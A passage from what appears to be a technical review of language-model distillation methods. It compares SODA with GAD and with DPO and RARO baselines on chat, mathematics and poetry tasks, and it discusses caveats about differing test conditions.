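With four of the same students, the same teacher and GPT-4o as judge, SODA matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 0.9 points on average. For the 7B student, SODA took about 4 hours instead of GAD's 40. However, Chen and colleagues copied GAD's scores from the original paper, and the test conditions differed somewhat. Their students always chose the most probable next word, while Ye and colleagues' students sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which could easily shift scores by a point. So SODA probably does about as well as GAD, but there is no good evidence that it does better.

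Chen and colleagues also changed the source of the rejected answers, using two 3B students. The table gives GPT-4o scores on LMSYS.

| Rejected answers | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own, from before training | 49.2 | 49.1 |
| Replaced with new ones at step 100 | 48.5 | 48.1 |
| Replaced with new ones at step 200 | 47.8 | 47.4 |
| Another student's | 48.0 | 48.2 |
| Deliberately bad ones from GPT-4o-mini | 47.7 | 46.9 |

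The student's own answers worked best, so showing a model what it tends to get wrong does help. But newer answers made the results worse, which contradicts the on-policy explanation. Chen and colleagues suggest that the student's newer answers are sometimes nearly as good as the teacher's, yet DPO still trains the student to avoid them. SODA therefore recommends its method only for students much weaker than their teacher. GAD has less of this problem because its reward compares the student's answers with each other.

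For chat, most of the measured gain seems to come from contrasting the teacher's answers with the student's, which requires neither a separate discriminator nor continual practice. Cai and colleagues tested a similar method as a baseline, using three rounds of DPO with the expert's answer preferred to the model's own, and it failed on reasoning. Its best result on Countdown was 40.4%, no better than fine-tuning, compared with 54.4% for RARO. With the 7B model on DeepMath, it reached 36.9%, below fine-tuning's 42.3% and far below RARO's 57.5%. The results on poetry were in between. With the 3B model, GPT-5 scored DPO's poems 69.8 out of 100 and RARO's 71.9, but in direct comparisons RARO's poems beat the published ones far more often than DPO's did.

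The difference probably arises because a teacher's chat answer is a complete example of what to write, while an expert's final answer to a mathematics problem doesn't show how to reach it. The model has to discover the reasoning through practice, which requires a reward. In Cai and colleagues' comparison, a likelihood reward gave the model the same opportunity to practise without a discriminator, but it did worse than RARO on all three tasks.
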